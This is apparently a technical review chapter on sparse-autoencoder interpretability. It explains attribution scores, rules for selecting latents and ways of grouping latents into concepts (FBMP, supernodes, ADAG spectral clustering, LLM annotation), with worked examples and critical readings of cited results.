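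*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) still uses the matrix, to measure how well the features found by interpretability methods match known concepts. But the matrix requires a lot of annotation. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) used 10,000 labelled examples for training and 5,000 for testing. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) objects that the entropy formula penalises latents that reflect one concept well and all the others equally poorly. A latent with 55% of its importance on one of ten concepts and 5% on each of the others has a disentanglement of only 0.27, even though it clearly stands for the first concept. A lasso may also put all its weight on one of two near-identical latents and none on the other, so a latent with a zero in the matrix may still carry information about the concept.

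### Attribution scores

Attribution starts from a number that the model produces. Let $y(x)$ be that number for input $x$, for instance the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is" after "The teachers". The most direct score is the change in $y$ when the analyst removes latent $j$ by setting it to zero:

$$E_j(x) = y(x) - y(x \mid z_j = 0)$$

A positive value means the latent was raising the output. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, subtract in the opposite order. When they have a matching pair of inputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", they replace the latent's value with its value on the other input, rather than with zero.

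Removing latents one at a time requires a separate run of the model for each. An approximation gives all the scores at once. If $y$ changes roughly in a straight line as the latent falls to zero, then

$$y(x \mid z_j = 0) \approx y(x) - z_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E_j(x) \approx z_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j}$$

The score is *activation times gradient*. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when the latent changes slightly, and the activation is how far the latent would drop if set to zero. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the score of every latent.

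The approximation fails when the output has levelled off. Suppose $y$ rises in step with a latent until the latent reaches 1 and then stays flat, and that the latent's activation is 4. The gradient at 4 is zero, so the score is zero, but removing the latent would lower the output by 1. *Integrated gradients* averages the gradient over $N$ points along the way:

$$E_j(x) \approx z_j \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \left.\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j}\right|_{\,z_j \,\to\, \frac{k}{N} z_j}$$

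With $N = 10$, the number Marks and colleagues use, the gradient is 1 at the first three points (0, 0.4 and 0.8) and zero at the other seven. The score is $4 \times 0.3 = 1.2$, which is much closer to the true effect but takes about ten times as much computation. Marks and colleagues compared both approximations with the exact effects on 30 inputs to a small language model. Activation times gradient was generally accurate but underestimated the effects in the earliest layers, where integrated gradients did considerably better.

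In general, a strong association does not let an analyst predict any of these effects. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove this for a broad class of models. Ordinary inputs move a model's activations only in certain directions. Two models can match on all of those inputs and still respond differently when an analyst moves the activations in another direction. In one of their examples, two activations are always equal and the output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone does not change the output.

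Guo and colleagues tested SAEs for four language models on tasks such as naming capitals and simple addition. They fitted a line that predicted the log probability of the answer from a latent's activity at the last position in the prompt. For latents selected by a statistical importance method, the actual first-order effect of a push was typically only 3% to 5% of what the line predicted. When they removed single latents, activation times gradient gave the right sign in 91% to 97% of the cases where anything changed, compared with only 17% to 35% for the line. This was partly because some latents were never active at the last position, so the line predicted no effect for them, which counted as a miss.

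In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that the importance method ranked first barely changed this probability. Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, though the edit to the activations was only a quarter as large. They chose the example afterwards under a rule that required a clear contrast, so it doesn't show how often this happens. In a wider comparison, they looked at the effects of *steering*, which means changing a latent's activation to influence what the model writes. Among latents that the importance method had selected, attribution ranked the latent with the largest steering effect first in 16 of 28 cases, and the method's own statistic did so in 3. When they pushed latents to five times their maximum observed activation, the attribution score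 was very inaccurate for most of them.

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, found a similar gap when they ranked latents by average activation instead of by a statistical test. They removed top-ranked latents from a language model on questions it had answered correctly from a short passage. Removing the ten with the highest average activation left 92% of the answers exactly right, while removing the ten with the highest activation times gradient left 51%. Removing latents from the bottom of either ranking did almost no harm, so many active latents hardly mattered for the answer.

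A high attribution score does not show what a latent represents. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell nurses from professors in short biographies, using data in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. Many of the latents with large effects detected gendered pronouns or names, and only a few responded to anything about the profession. The scores were correct, because the classifier did rely on gender. But an analyst who chose the top-scoring latent to represent "nurse" might well have picked one that detected "she". Someone had to read what each latent responded to, or compare it with annotations, to tell what it represented.

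### A worked example

Suppose an analyst scores three latents on two inputs. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the values on the first and second input.

| Latent | Activation | Gradient | Attribution | Signed mean | Absolute mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4, 4 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Q | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| R | 2, 2 | 1, −1 | 2, −2 | 0 | 2 |

Ranking by activation selects P, which has the highest activation but the weakest effect on either input. Ranking by activation times gradient favours Q. R comes last under a signed mean because its two contributions cancel, but it ties with Q under a mean of absolute values.

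R might be an ordinary latent that responds to plural nouns and raises the probability of "are". Suppose the output is the log probability of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. R contributes +2 after "The keys". After "The key to the cabinets", it responds to "cabinets", raises the probability of the wrong verb and contributes −2, so its signed mean is 0. If the analyst instead measures the log probability of "are" minus that of "is", R contributes +2 both times and its signed mean is 2. The mean changes because the output is defined differently, even though the latent and the inputs are the same.

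Both ways of averaging are in use. Marks and colleagues average the signed effects over examples and compare the size of the average with a threshold, so they would drop R if they measured correct minus wrong. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) warn in *DCI-ES* that importance matrices have the same problem, because a latent that helps some predictions and hurts others may have an average importance of zero. They suggest averaging absolute values as a possible remedy. A signed mean suits an analyst who wants to push the output one way. The absolute mean is safer for finding out what the model uses, but it hides the direction of the effect, so it makes sense to report both.

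### Rules for choosing

Once the latents have scores, the analyst needs a rule for how many to keep. An early rule decided this from correlations. Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, took pairs of images that shared a concept, such as two pictures of the same digit. They computed the correlation between the two images' values on each of the model's $N$ dimensions, and added these up to get a score $s_F$ for concept $F$. The concept then received

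$$N_F = \left\lfloor \frac{e^{s_F}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}\, N \right\rfloor$$

dimensions, where the sum also includes a remainder for everything the listed concepts missed. For coloured digits, they gave "digit" 12 of an autoencoder's 64 dimensions and "colour" 19. In a classifier that ignored colour, the figures were 22 and 11, as one would hope.

This rule sets the number of dimensions for a concept but doesn't identify which existing ones to use. Esser and colleagues trained a second, reversible network to rearrange the model's representation into blocks of those sizes. Their score also assumes, for simplicity, that the paired values are jointly normal, and negative correlations cancel positive ones. Analysts who work with SAEs usually start from the individual latents instead.

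The simplest rule for individual latents is to keep the one with the best score. This rule always produces a representative, even if that score is poor, so the score should be reported with the choice.

Keeping the top $k$ allows for concepts that several latents share, but someone has to choose $k$. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) steered two language models with between 100 and 1,500 latents, chosen by four association scores that included mutual information. As the number of latents grew, results improved quickly at first and then levelled off or got worse. They also kept the top 50 latents and replaced the next 50 with random picks from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the 32 sets they tried this way beat the original top 100, so the top 100 is not the best possible set, though a few would be expected to do well by luck.

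No association score was best in every case. Of four scores used to choose dimensions for steering sentiment, one that combined the size and frequency of activation was the worst on Llama 2 7B and the best on Gemma 2 2B. The reverse was true of mutual information. An analyst therefore can't choose a score for one model based on how well it worked on another.

A threshold keeps every latent above a fixed score, so the number kept varies from case to case. Marks and colleagues measured how much of the model's performance survived when they kept only the chosen latents and replaced all the others with their average values. About 100 units preserved most of a small model's performance on subject–verb agreement, and about 500 did so for Gemma 2 2B. These units included the SAEs' reconstruction errors, which nobody can label. To get a set small enough to read and label, the team raised the threshold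 until 86 units remained for the small model and 223 for Gemma. Both sets preserved only about 21% of the performance, so accurate labels for sets of this size can still leave most of the behaviour unexplained.

The analyst can also fix a share of the total attribution in advance and keep the smallest set of latents that reaches it. In the example above, the absolute means add up to 4.4. Q and R account for 4.0 of this, or 91%, so a 90% rule keeps them and drops P. The signed means add up to 2.4. Q accounts for only 83% of this, so the same rule keeps Q and P and drops R. Keeping 90% of the attribution may not keep 90% of the model's performance, because the effects of removing several latents need not add up.

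### Attribution-guided distillation

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, use the 90% rule repeatedly to look for latents that remain useful after retraining. A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries. Its first latents must reconstruct the model's activations on their own, and each larger group adds detail. This encourages the early latents to stay general. Martin-Linares and Ling reserve a *core* of latents that takes part in every one of these reconstructions, and choose its members in cycles:

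1. They train a Matryoshka SAE, or in the first round start from a published one.
2. They score each latent in the core and the smallest nested group. At every sampled position in the text, they multiply the latent's activation by the gradient of the model's next-word prediction error along the latent's decoder direction, and take the absolute value. The latent's score is the 99th percentile of these values.
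3. They rank the latents and keep the smallest set with 90% of the total score.
4. They copy the encoder directions of this set into a new SAE and freeze them. Everything else, including the whole decoder, starts again from random values.

Training ran for seven cycles on 500 million tokens of text, with a dictionary of about 65,000 latents for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The final core contained the 197 latents chosen in both of the last two cycles, about 0.3% of the dictionary.

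To check that these directions were worth keeping, they trained one SAE with the distilled core and another with a random core of the same size. The random core gradually stopped activating during training, while the distilled one stayed active. So the choice of frozen directions matters, but random directions are a weak baseline, and trained latents with similar influence would have made a harder test.

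They then built new SAEs around the core and compared them with ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on standard benchmarks. The new SAEs matched or beat the ordinary ones on several measures. The clearest gains were on feature absorption and on a test of whether one property of an entity, such as a city's country, can change without affecting others. Scores for automatically written labels fell sharply in the versions with the fewest active latents. The main comparison let the core be active without limit, which gave the new SAEs more active latents, but a version with the ordinary limit showed similar trends.

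The core depends on the settings. When Martin-Linares and Ling varied the number of active latents, many of the chosen latents carried over from cycle to cycle only at 160 and 320, and training collapsed at 640. Repeated cycles take a lot of compute, and activation times gradient only approximates the effect of removing a latent. Because the chosen encoder directions were frozen, a latent that lasted was selected again with a new decoder, not rediscovered in an independent training run. Its threshold and effect could also change, so a label from one cycle might not fit the next. The 197 latents represent what helps this model predict text in general, and nothing in the procedure links them to particular human concepts.

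### Latents that detect and latents that produce

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE's encoder as a detector and its decoder as a generator. A latent may detect one thing and produce another. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure both detection and generation.

They begin by finding the twenty tokens (words or parts of words) that a latent's decoder direction most promotes. To do this, they apply the model's final output step directly to that direction, a technique known as the logit lens. Call this list $\ell$. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent, $T$, that also appear in $\ell$:

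$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplify the latent. Let $p$ be the probability of the best-ranked token from $\ell$ after this, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, with $p_0$ and $r_0$ the same quantities beforehand. Then

$$S_{\text{out}} = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p - \left(1 - \frac{r_0}{|V|}\right) p_0$$

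Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random latents in each layer of two Gemma 2 models, 6,800 in all. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few latents scored high on both. One latent in layer 8 was active on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it moderately had little effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write fluent sentences about hair.

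They then tested whether the output score identifies latents that are good for steering. They measured success by counting how many of a latent's promoted tokens appeared in 20 tokens of generated text. The average was between 0.5 and 0.6 for all latents, and between 1.1 and 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Dropping latents at random did not raise the average in this way. Selecting latents from late layers does not fully explain the gain, since those latents averaged only about 0.8 without the output score filter. The test is somewhat circular, because the same token list defines both the output score and success.

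A more independent test used AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered text for the presence of the concept, fluency and obedience to instructions. Compared with Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered results, filtering the latents raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. They describe the gain as two- to threefold, but that compares their filtered results with the lower scores published with AxBench. Asking the model for the concept in the prompt scored above 1.07. AxBench pairs each concept with a particular latent, so removing a latent also removes its concept from the average. The results therefore show that an analyst can recognise many unsuitable latents in advance, but not that every concept has a better one.

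The input score is narrower than an association score. A latent could be active on every legal document and still have an input score of zero if the words that activate it are not the ones it promotes. An analyst choosing a latent to monitor what a model reads should compare its activity with annotations, and the output score matters little. An analyst choosing a latent to change what a model writes needs evidence of its effects, including side effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) reports that properties such as a latent's decoder direction and the latents usually active alongside it partly predict how consistent its effect will be and how far it will spread.

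### What a representative hides

A report that names only the chosen latent leaves out the data, the output and the dictionary behind the choice. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) ranked learned dimensions for an image classifier's concept of a rabbit by how much of the variation in the classifier's output each one accounted for. With dimensions from an existing method, the top one was the rabbit's head. With their own method, it was the fur on the body. The classifier and the kind of score were the same, but the available dimensions differed. Bhusal and colleagues trained theirs to preserve the classifier's predictions, which is some reason to prefer them, because we can learn little about a classifier by ranking dimensions that don't preserve its predictions. When they rebuilt the classifier's activations from the older method's dimensions, accuracy on pictures of trains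 fell from 100% to 40%.

An average can also hide inputs on which the representative does the opposite of what its label suggests. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites evidence that steering effects vary with the input and the wording of the prompt, and are sometimes the opposite of what was intended. Latent R is an example of how a score can miss such reversals.

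Most averages give low scores to latents for rare concepts. A latent that contributes 50 on one input in a thousand and nothing on the rest has a mean of 0.05, so it ranks below one that contributes 0.1 on every input. The 99th percentile, which Martin-Linares and Ling use, penalises rarity even more. A latent active at fewer than 1% of the sampled positions has a 99th percentile of zero and cannot enter the core, however much it matters when active. In general text, that would probably exclude a latent for Texas. An analyst interested in a rare concept should score latents on inputs where the concept occurs.

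Redundant latents are harder to find because if two latents can each do the same job, removing either one changes nothing, and both get a removal score of zero. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found three such latents. Suppressing any one of them left the model's answers to unrelated tasks intact, but suppressing all three reduced the answers to placeholder text. Their decoder directions were nearly perpendicular, so a search for similar directions would not have grouped them either.

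Such a search can help when redundant latents do point in similar directions. Liu and colleagues found that some low-ranked latents closely resembled the direction that best separated positive from negative examples, probably because the SAE had split a concept. They replaced some of the top $k$ latents with close neighbours of the highest-ranked ones. On Gemma 2 2B, the success rate at making text less toxic rose from 71.3% to 75.5% for latents chosen by mutual information, but only from 73.77% to 73.79% for those chosen by difference in average activation. An analyst can also add latents to a set one at a time as long as the match with the concept improves, or cluster latents whose attributions rise and fall together.

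## Combining several dimensions into one concept

Once an analyst has chosen several latents for a concept, *aggregation* combines their activations into one unit. This requires a rule for combining the activations and, where nobody has annotated the concept, some other evidence about which latents belong together.

### What each rule assumes

Let $G$ be a group of $n$ latents and $z_i$ the activation of latent $i$. The commonest rules each turn the group into a single number:

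$$u_{\text{OR}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any } z_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad u_{\max} = \max_{i \in G} z_i \qquad u_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i \in G} z_i \qquad u_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \in G} z_i$$

Suppose an SAE has split "striped" into one latent for striped wings and one for striped bellies. On three photographs the rules give:

| Photograph | Wing latent | Belly latent | OR | Maximum | Sum | Mean |
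|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boldly striped wings | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Faintly striped belly | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Stripes on both | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

OR labels all three birds as striped without ranking them. The maximum ranks the first photograph above the third, while the sum and the mean rank them equally. If the analyst adds a latent for striped tails that is inactive on all three photographs, only the mean changes, falling by a third.

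The OR rule assumes that any one active member is enough to show that the concept is present. This suits a concept that the SAE has split across several latents, but a false alarm from any member becomes a false alarm for the group. If each of ten latents is wrongly active on 2% of the inputs without the concept, and their errors are independent, the group is wrongly active on $1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$ of them. The AND rule requires all members to be active, which assumes that each one is broader than the concept and is always active when the concept is present. This makes false alarms rarer but misses more common. Taking the maximum works like OR but keeps the strength of the activation, so it also needs members with similar scales. A latent that typically reaches 2 will hardly ever set the maximum in a group with one that typically reaches 50.

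Summing the members' activations is appropriate when their contributions add up. For example, if each member copies a general latent on its own share of the inputs, the sum reproduces that latent exactly. Summing is less suitable for two near-duplicates, because it counts the same contribution twice. A mean makes groups of different sizes easier to compare, but it understates a concept split across several latents. If only one of four members is active at a time, the mean is a quarter of that member's activation.

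Some concepts, such as the angle of Eastwood and Williams's teapot, don't fit into a single number at all. At 0 degrees the sine and cosine are 0 and 1, and at 90 degrees they are 1 and 0. All four rules give the same result for both angles, although the pair of values tells them apart. The alternative is to keep the group's joint contribution as a vector,

$$v = \sum_{i \in G} z_i\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. This vector lies in the *subspace* that the members' directions span. Keeping it assumes that position within the subspace means something, and the analyst must still work out what. A subspace also gives no yes or no until somebody draws a boundary in it.

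Numbers are probably the best-studied case. Researchers have presented evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometric operations. *Transcoders* resemble SAEs but learn to imitate what a block of the model computes instead of reconstructing its activations. On addition tasks, their latents look like entries in a lookup table, each covering certain combinations of inputs. In a joint review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe this as "shattering" the geometry. An analyst who combined the entries with a logical OR could tell that an addition was under way, but not that 41 is close to 42.

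A subspace can also miss latents that matter. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) cites work on subspaces that track a number's size and its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only these subspaces preserved much of a model's performance at addition. But some latents that mattered in the paper's own analysis, such as those for numbers starting with 95, do not fit a periodic pattern.

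### Building a group from annotations

With annotations, an analyst can test combinations directly. Klotz and colleagues do this with *Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit* (FBMP), which treats both the annotations and the activations as on or off and combines latents by OR. It works as follows:

1. Begin with the *residual*, the inputs that show the concept but on which no chosen latent is active. At the start, this is every input with the concept.
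2. Compare each latent with the residual and pick the one that matches it best.
3. Combine this latent with those already chosen, and compute the F1 of the combination against the full annotations.
4. If F1 has not risen, drop the new latent and stop. Otherwise keep it, remove the inputs it covers from the residual, and return to step 2 unless the group has reached its maximum size.

The comparison in step 2 uses a variant of F1 that can favour precision:

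$$F_\beta = \frac{(1 + \beta^2) \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\beta^2 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is the ordinary F1. Klotz and colleagues recommend $\beta = 0.5$ because, when members are combined with OR, a later member can cover cases that an earlier one missed but cannot cancel its false alarms.

Take ten inputs, with the concept present in inputs 1 to 5, and four latents:

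| Latent | Active on | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 | F1 against the residual once A is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–3 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0 |
| B | 1–3 and 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0 |
| C | 4–5 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| D | 1–10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

An analyst who keeps the two latents with the highest F1 picks A and either B or D, which tie for second. A and B together are active on inputs 1 to 3 and 6. Their F1 is 0.67, lower than A's alone, because B adds only a false alarm. A and D together do no better. FBMP also starts with A, which leaves inputs 4 and 5 as the residual, and C matches these exactly. A and C together are active on inputs 1 to 5, so their F1 is 1.0, although C had the lowest F1 of the four. No other latent can improve on this, so the procedure stops.

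One formula in the paper uses AND for the combination, but the algorithm and the text both use OR. In this example A and C don't overlap, so AND would match nothing. But OR can match too much, as in the "striped belly" example, where it included striped wings and plain bellies. A latent for "yellow", which Klotz and colleagues suggest could serve both "yellow head" and "yellow throat", would also match too much. FBMP can combine the pieces of a split concept, but it can't narrow a broad latent. It is also greedy, so it never removes an early member that later ones have made unnecessary.

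Klotz and colleagues tested the procedure on real latents using photographs of birds annotated with 312 attributes (the CUB dataset) and everyday scenes annotated with 80 kinds of object (COCO). They trained four SAE designs on activations from two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents. A larger dictionary makes chance matches more likely, and the scores of an untrained SAE with random weights rose steadily with dictionary size. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the untrained SAE's score from the trained one's.

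Klotz and colleagues found that groups of up to three latents consistently matched the annotations better than the best single latent. Picking the top latents by individual F1 failed in the same way as in the example. For one design on COCO with 2,048 latents, the score above the untrained baseline fell to 0.16 when they took the top ten, while FBMP with the same limit scored 0.40. When they allowed up to twenty latents per bird attribute, FBMP used five or fewer for half of the attributes. They suspect that the SAE has not properly learned the few attributes that needed more than ten. This seems right, since an OR of enough narrow latents can memorise almost any set of photographs.

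On the bird photographs, every SAE scored well below a supervised classifier that used the vision model's full activations. The activations therefore contained information about the attributes, but small groups of latents recovered only part of it. Klotz and colleagues also tried a method that picks latents for a weighted sum, which takes activation strength into account. It was competitive on COCO when the dictionaries were smaller, but close to useless on the birds. This is weak evidence against weighted sums in general, because the annotations are yes or no and the matching score counts latents only as on or off.

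### Checking the groups with edited images

A good match can still be misleading. For "sports ball", the four images that most activated one matched latent were all tennis scenes, and one of them contained no visible ball. Klotz and colleagues made their edited image pairs to catch such cases. The edit replaces one attribute with another in the bird pairs, such as a solid belly with a striped one, and removes one kind of object in the COCO pairs.

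Let $u_{\text{add}}$ and $u_{\text{rem}}$ be the OR activations of the groups for the added and the removed attribute before the edit, and $\hat{u}_{\text{add}}$ and $\hat{u}_{\text{rem}}$ the same activations afterwards. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, is the average over all pairs of

$$\left(\hat{u}_{\text{add}} - u_{\text{add}}\right) - \left(\hat{u}_{\text{rem}} - u_{\text{rem}}\right)$$

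If the "striped belly" group switches on and the "solid belly" group switches off, the pair scores $1 - (-1) = 2$. For COCO the first bracket is zero, so a pair can score at most 1. Under the OR rule, if one member of the "striped belly" group is already active because the wings are striped, the group is on before and after the edit and contributes nothing, even if another member responds to the belly correctly.

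Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero, as expected. The bird SAEs mentioned earlier, whose match improved while their responses worsened, kept only the $K$ largest activations and used CLIP. Their match peaked at 2,048 latents, well past the size at which their TAPAScore began to fall sharply. On COCO, the match levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 latents, and the TAPAScore then declined in three of the four designs, in one of them only at the largest size. The fourth, the Matryoshka SAE, improved up to 2,048 latents but scored lower overall. The declines were milder with DINOv2, so the vision model also matters.

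Across all configurations, match and TAPAScore were positively correlated on the bird data. On COCO, the correlation was near zero for FBMP and negative for single latents. This may be because a larger dictionary contains more latents for backgrounds and for objects that often appear with the concept, and a search for the best match will sometimes pick them. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, which fits most of their results, though the best size varied with the design and the data.

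The test itself is somewhat noisy. Klotz and colleagues checked by hand all 2,534 COCO pairs they kept. Of the 2,933 bird pairs, they checked only those that a classifier had flagged, and a blind recheck suggested that about one in ten of the others was faulty. They also measured how often an edit changed groups for attributes it should not have affected. The rate was 12% on COCO and 21% on the birds. They call this low, but 21% is high for anyone who wants to rely on a single group.

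Annotations also limit which concepts the method can find. For "orange upperparts", three of the four images that most activated the group showed birds with orange underparts instead. The latents responded to the colour but not its location, and the OR rule could not add the location. Purple underparts are rare in the collection, and none of the top four images for that attribute showed them.

### Grouping by hand

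Usually nobody has annotated the concepts that matter on a given prompt. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic faced this problem with *attribution graphs*. The nodes of such a graph are the latents active on one prompt, the input tokens, the candidate outputs and the reconstruction errors. Each edge measures how much one node directly contributes to another. Even after they removed the less influential nodes, a graph often had hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so they grouped related latents by hand into *supernodes*, which they treated as single nodes.

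Ameisen and colleagues give an 18-layer language model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completes with "DAG". Three latents are active on "Digital", each for different spellings and contexts of the word. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three latents contribute positively to the same later nodes, so the researchers group them into one supernode. On a prompt about digital cameras, the same three latents might belong in separate supernodes.

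They had no fixed criterion for grouping latents. Depending on the claim they wanted to make about the mechanism, they grouped latents that are active in similar contexts, promote similar words or have similar edges. They generally wanted the members of a group to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering the latents by decoder direction and by their connections in the graph, but no automated method covered all the groupings they needed.

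This flexibility let them use latents that would look wrong in isolation. Their "Michael Jordan" supernode includes latents for other celebrities and one that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name. They included these latents because each responds partly to something relevant to the prompt. That is reasonable for one prompt, but it means the group can't serve as a detector for Michael Jordan elsewhere.

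To test a supernode, they reversed the sign of every member's activation and tracked the total activation of other supernodes as a fraction of its original value. This is the sum rule, and large members dominate it. In a group with one activation of 10 and four of 1, switching off all four small members would reduce the total by only 29%.

Ameisen and colleagues write that manual grouping is labour-intensive and probably loses information. They did not measure how coherent their groups were, leaving readers to judge. Manual grouping also makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism carries over from one prompt to another, because different members of a category may be active each time. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them, as a general "say 'during'" latent would be. A supernode built from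 one of these prompts would miss some of the latents that do the same job on the next. The latents also became narrower as the transcoder grew.

### Grouping by effects

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate the grouping with a description of what each unit does on a set of prompts. Their units are individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, though the method also works with trained dictionaries. For each prompt, a neuron gets an *attribution profile* made of two lists:

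$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}, \qquad c_j = m\, \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m}$$

Here $m$ is the neuron's activation, $x_i$ is the vector for input token $i$, and $y_j$ is the model's score for output token $j$. The first list shows which prompt words contributed to the neuron's activation, and the second shows which answers' scores the neuron raised or lowered. Both lists use the same value-times-gradient approximation as an attribution score. Arora and colleagues prefer these profiles to the text around a neuron's strongest activations, because the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

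To compare two neurons on a prompt, they take the cosine $A$ between the input lists and the cosine $C$ between the output lists. They set negative values to zero, writing $A^+$ and $C^+$ for the results, and combine them with a harmonic mean:

$$s = \frac{2\,A^+ C^+}{A^+ + C^+}$$

A harmonic mean is high only if both parts are. Two neurons with $A = 0.9$ and $C = 0.1$ get a similarity of 0.18, where an ordinary mean would give 0.5. If two neurons both respond to "Dallas" but one contributes positively to "Austin" and the other negatively, $C$ is negative and the similarity is zero. This matters because Arora and colleagues next represent each group by the mean of its members' profiles, where opposing contributions would cancel, like those of latent R in the earlier example.

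They average the similarities over the prompts on which both neurons appear in the graph, which gives a matrix $S$, and then apply *spectral clustering*. The method treats neurons as points joined by links whose strengths are the entries of $S$, and computes

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} S\, D^{-1/2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds each neuron's total similarity to all the others. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the $k$ smallest eigenvalues give every neuron $k$ coordinates, which place strongly linked neurons close together. A standard procedure, $k$-means, then divides the points into $k$ groups. The analyst chooses $k$ by hand.

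Arora and colleagues compared this with other methods on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They used three measures. Size imbalance is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their mean. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when neurons resemble their own group more than the nearest other one. The last measure is the share of pairs within a group whose output contributions all have opposite signs. Some of their results for 64 groups are:

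| Method | Size imbalance | Silhouette | Opposing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, spectral clustering as above | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean with negatives set to zero, same clustering | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| Ordinary mean with negatives set to zero, $L$ not normalised | 2.04 | 0.27 | 5.2% |
| $k$-means on the joined profiles | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |

The harmonic mean keeps opposing neurons apart and the groups similar in size. Its silhouette score of 0.19 is not the highest and is low in any case, which means many neurons lie near the border between groups. None of the three measures compares the grouping with one known to be correct. The similarity formula also penalises opposing effects, which partly guarantees the separation of opposing neurons.

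The groups affected the model's answers. Llama normally gives "Austin" a 96.5% probability as the answer to the Dallas question. When Arora and colleagues switched off a group labelled "Dallas Texas", this fell to 52.7% and the probability of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Switching off most of the other groups, one at a time, changed little.

Spectral clustering places every neuron in exactly one group, including neurons that don't fit any group. In ADAG, a neuron for "yellow" would have to go in the heads group, the throats group, or a group of its own. FBMP allows one latent to be assigned to several concepts and leaves most latents out.

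### Grouping by description

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) test a much simpler method in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. A language model, GPT-5 mini, describes each latent using five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The same model then uses these descriptions to group the latents. It proposes named groups from the 50 most influential latents, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and finally merges, renames or drops groups. At each stage, its input also includes the prompt and the studied model's three most likely next tokens. It may leave latents ungrouped. Annotating a graph with about 585 latents this way costs around 60 cents, whereas a researcher may need one to two hours for a full graph.

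They compared the results with 15 human-annotated graphs of Gemma 2 2B. A language model wrote one description for each group, and two tests measured how well it fitted. In the latent test, a language model had to pick the one description out of ten that belonged to a latent in the group. In the text test, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activate latents in the group.

| Grouping | Latent test | Text test | Latents per group |
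|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Automatic, 50 most influential latents | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Automatic, all latents | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | not given |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | not applicable |

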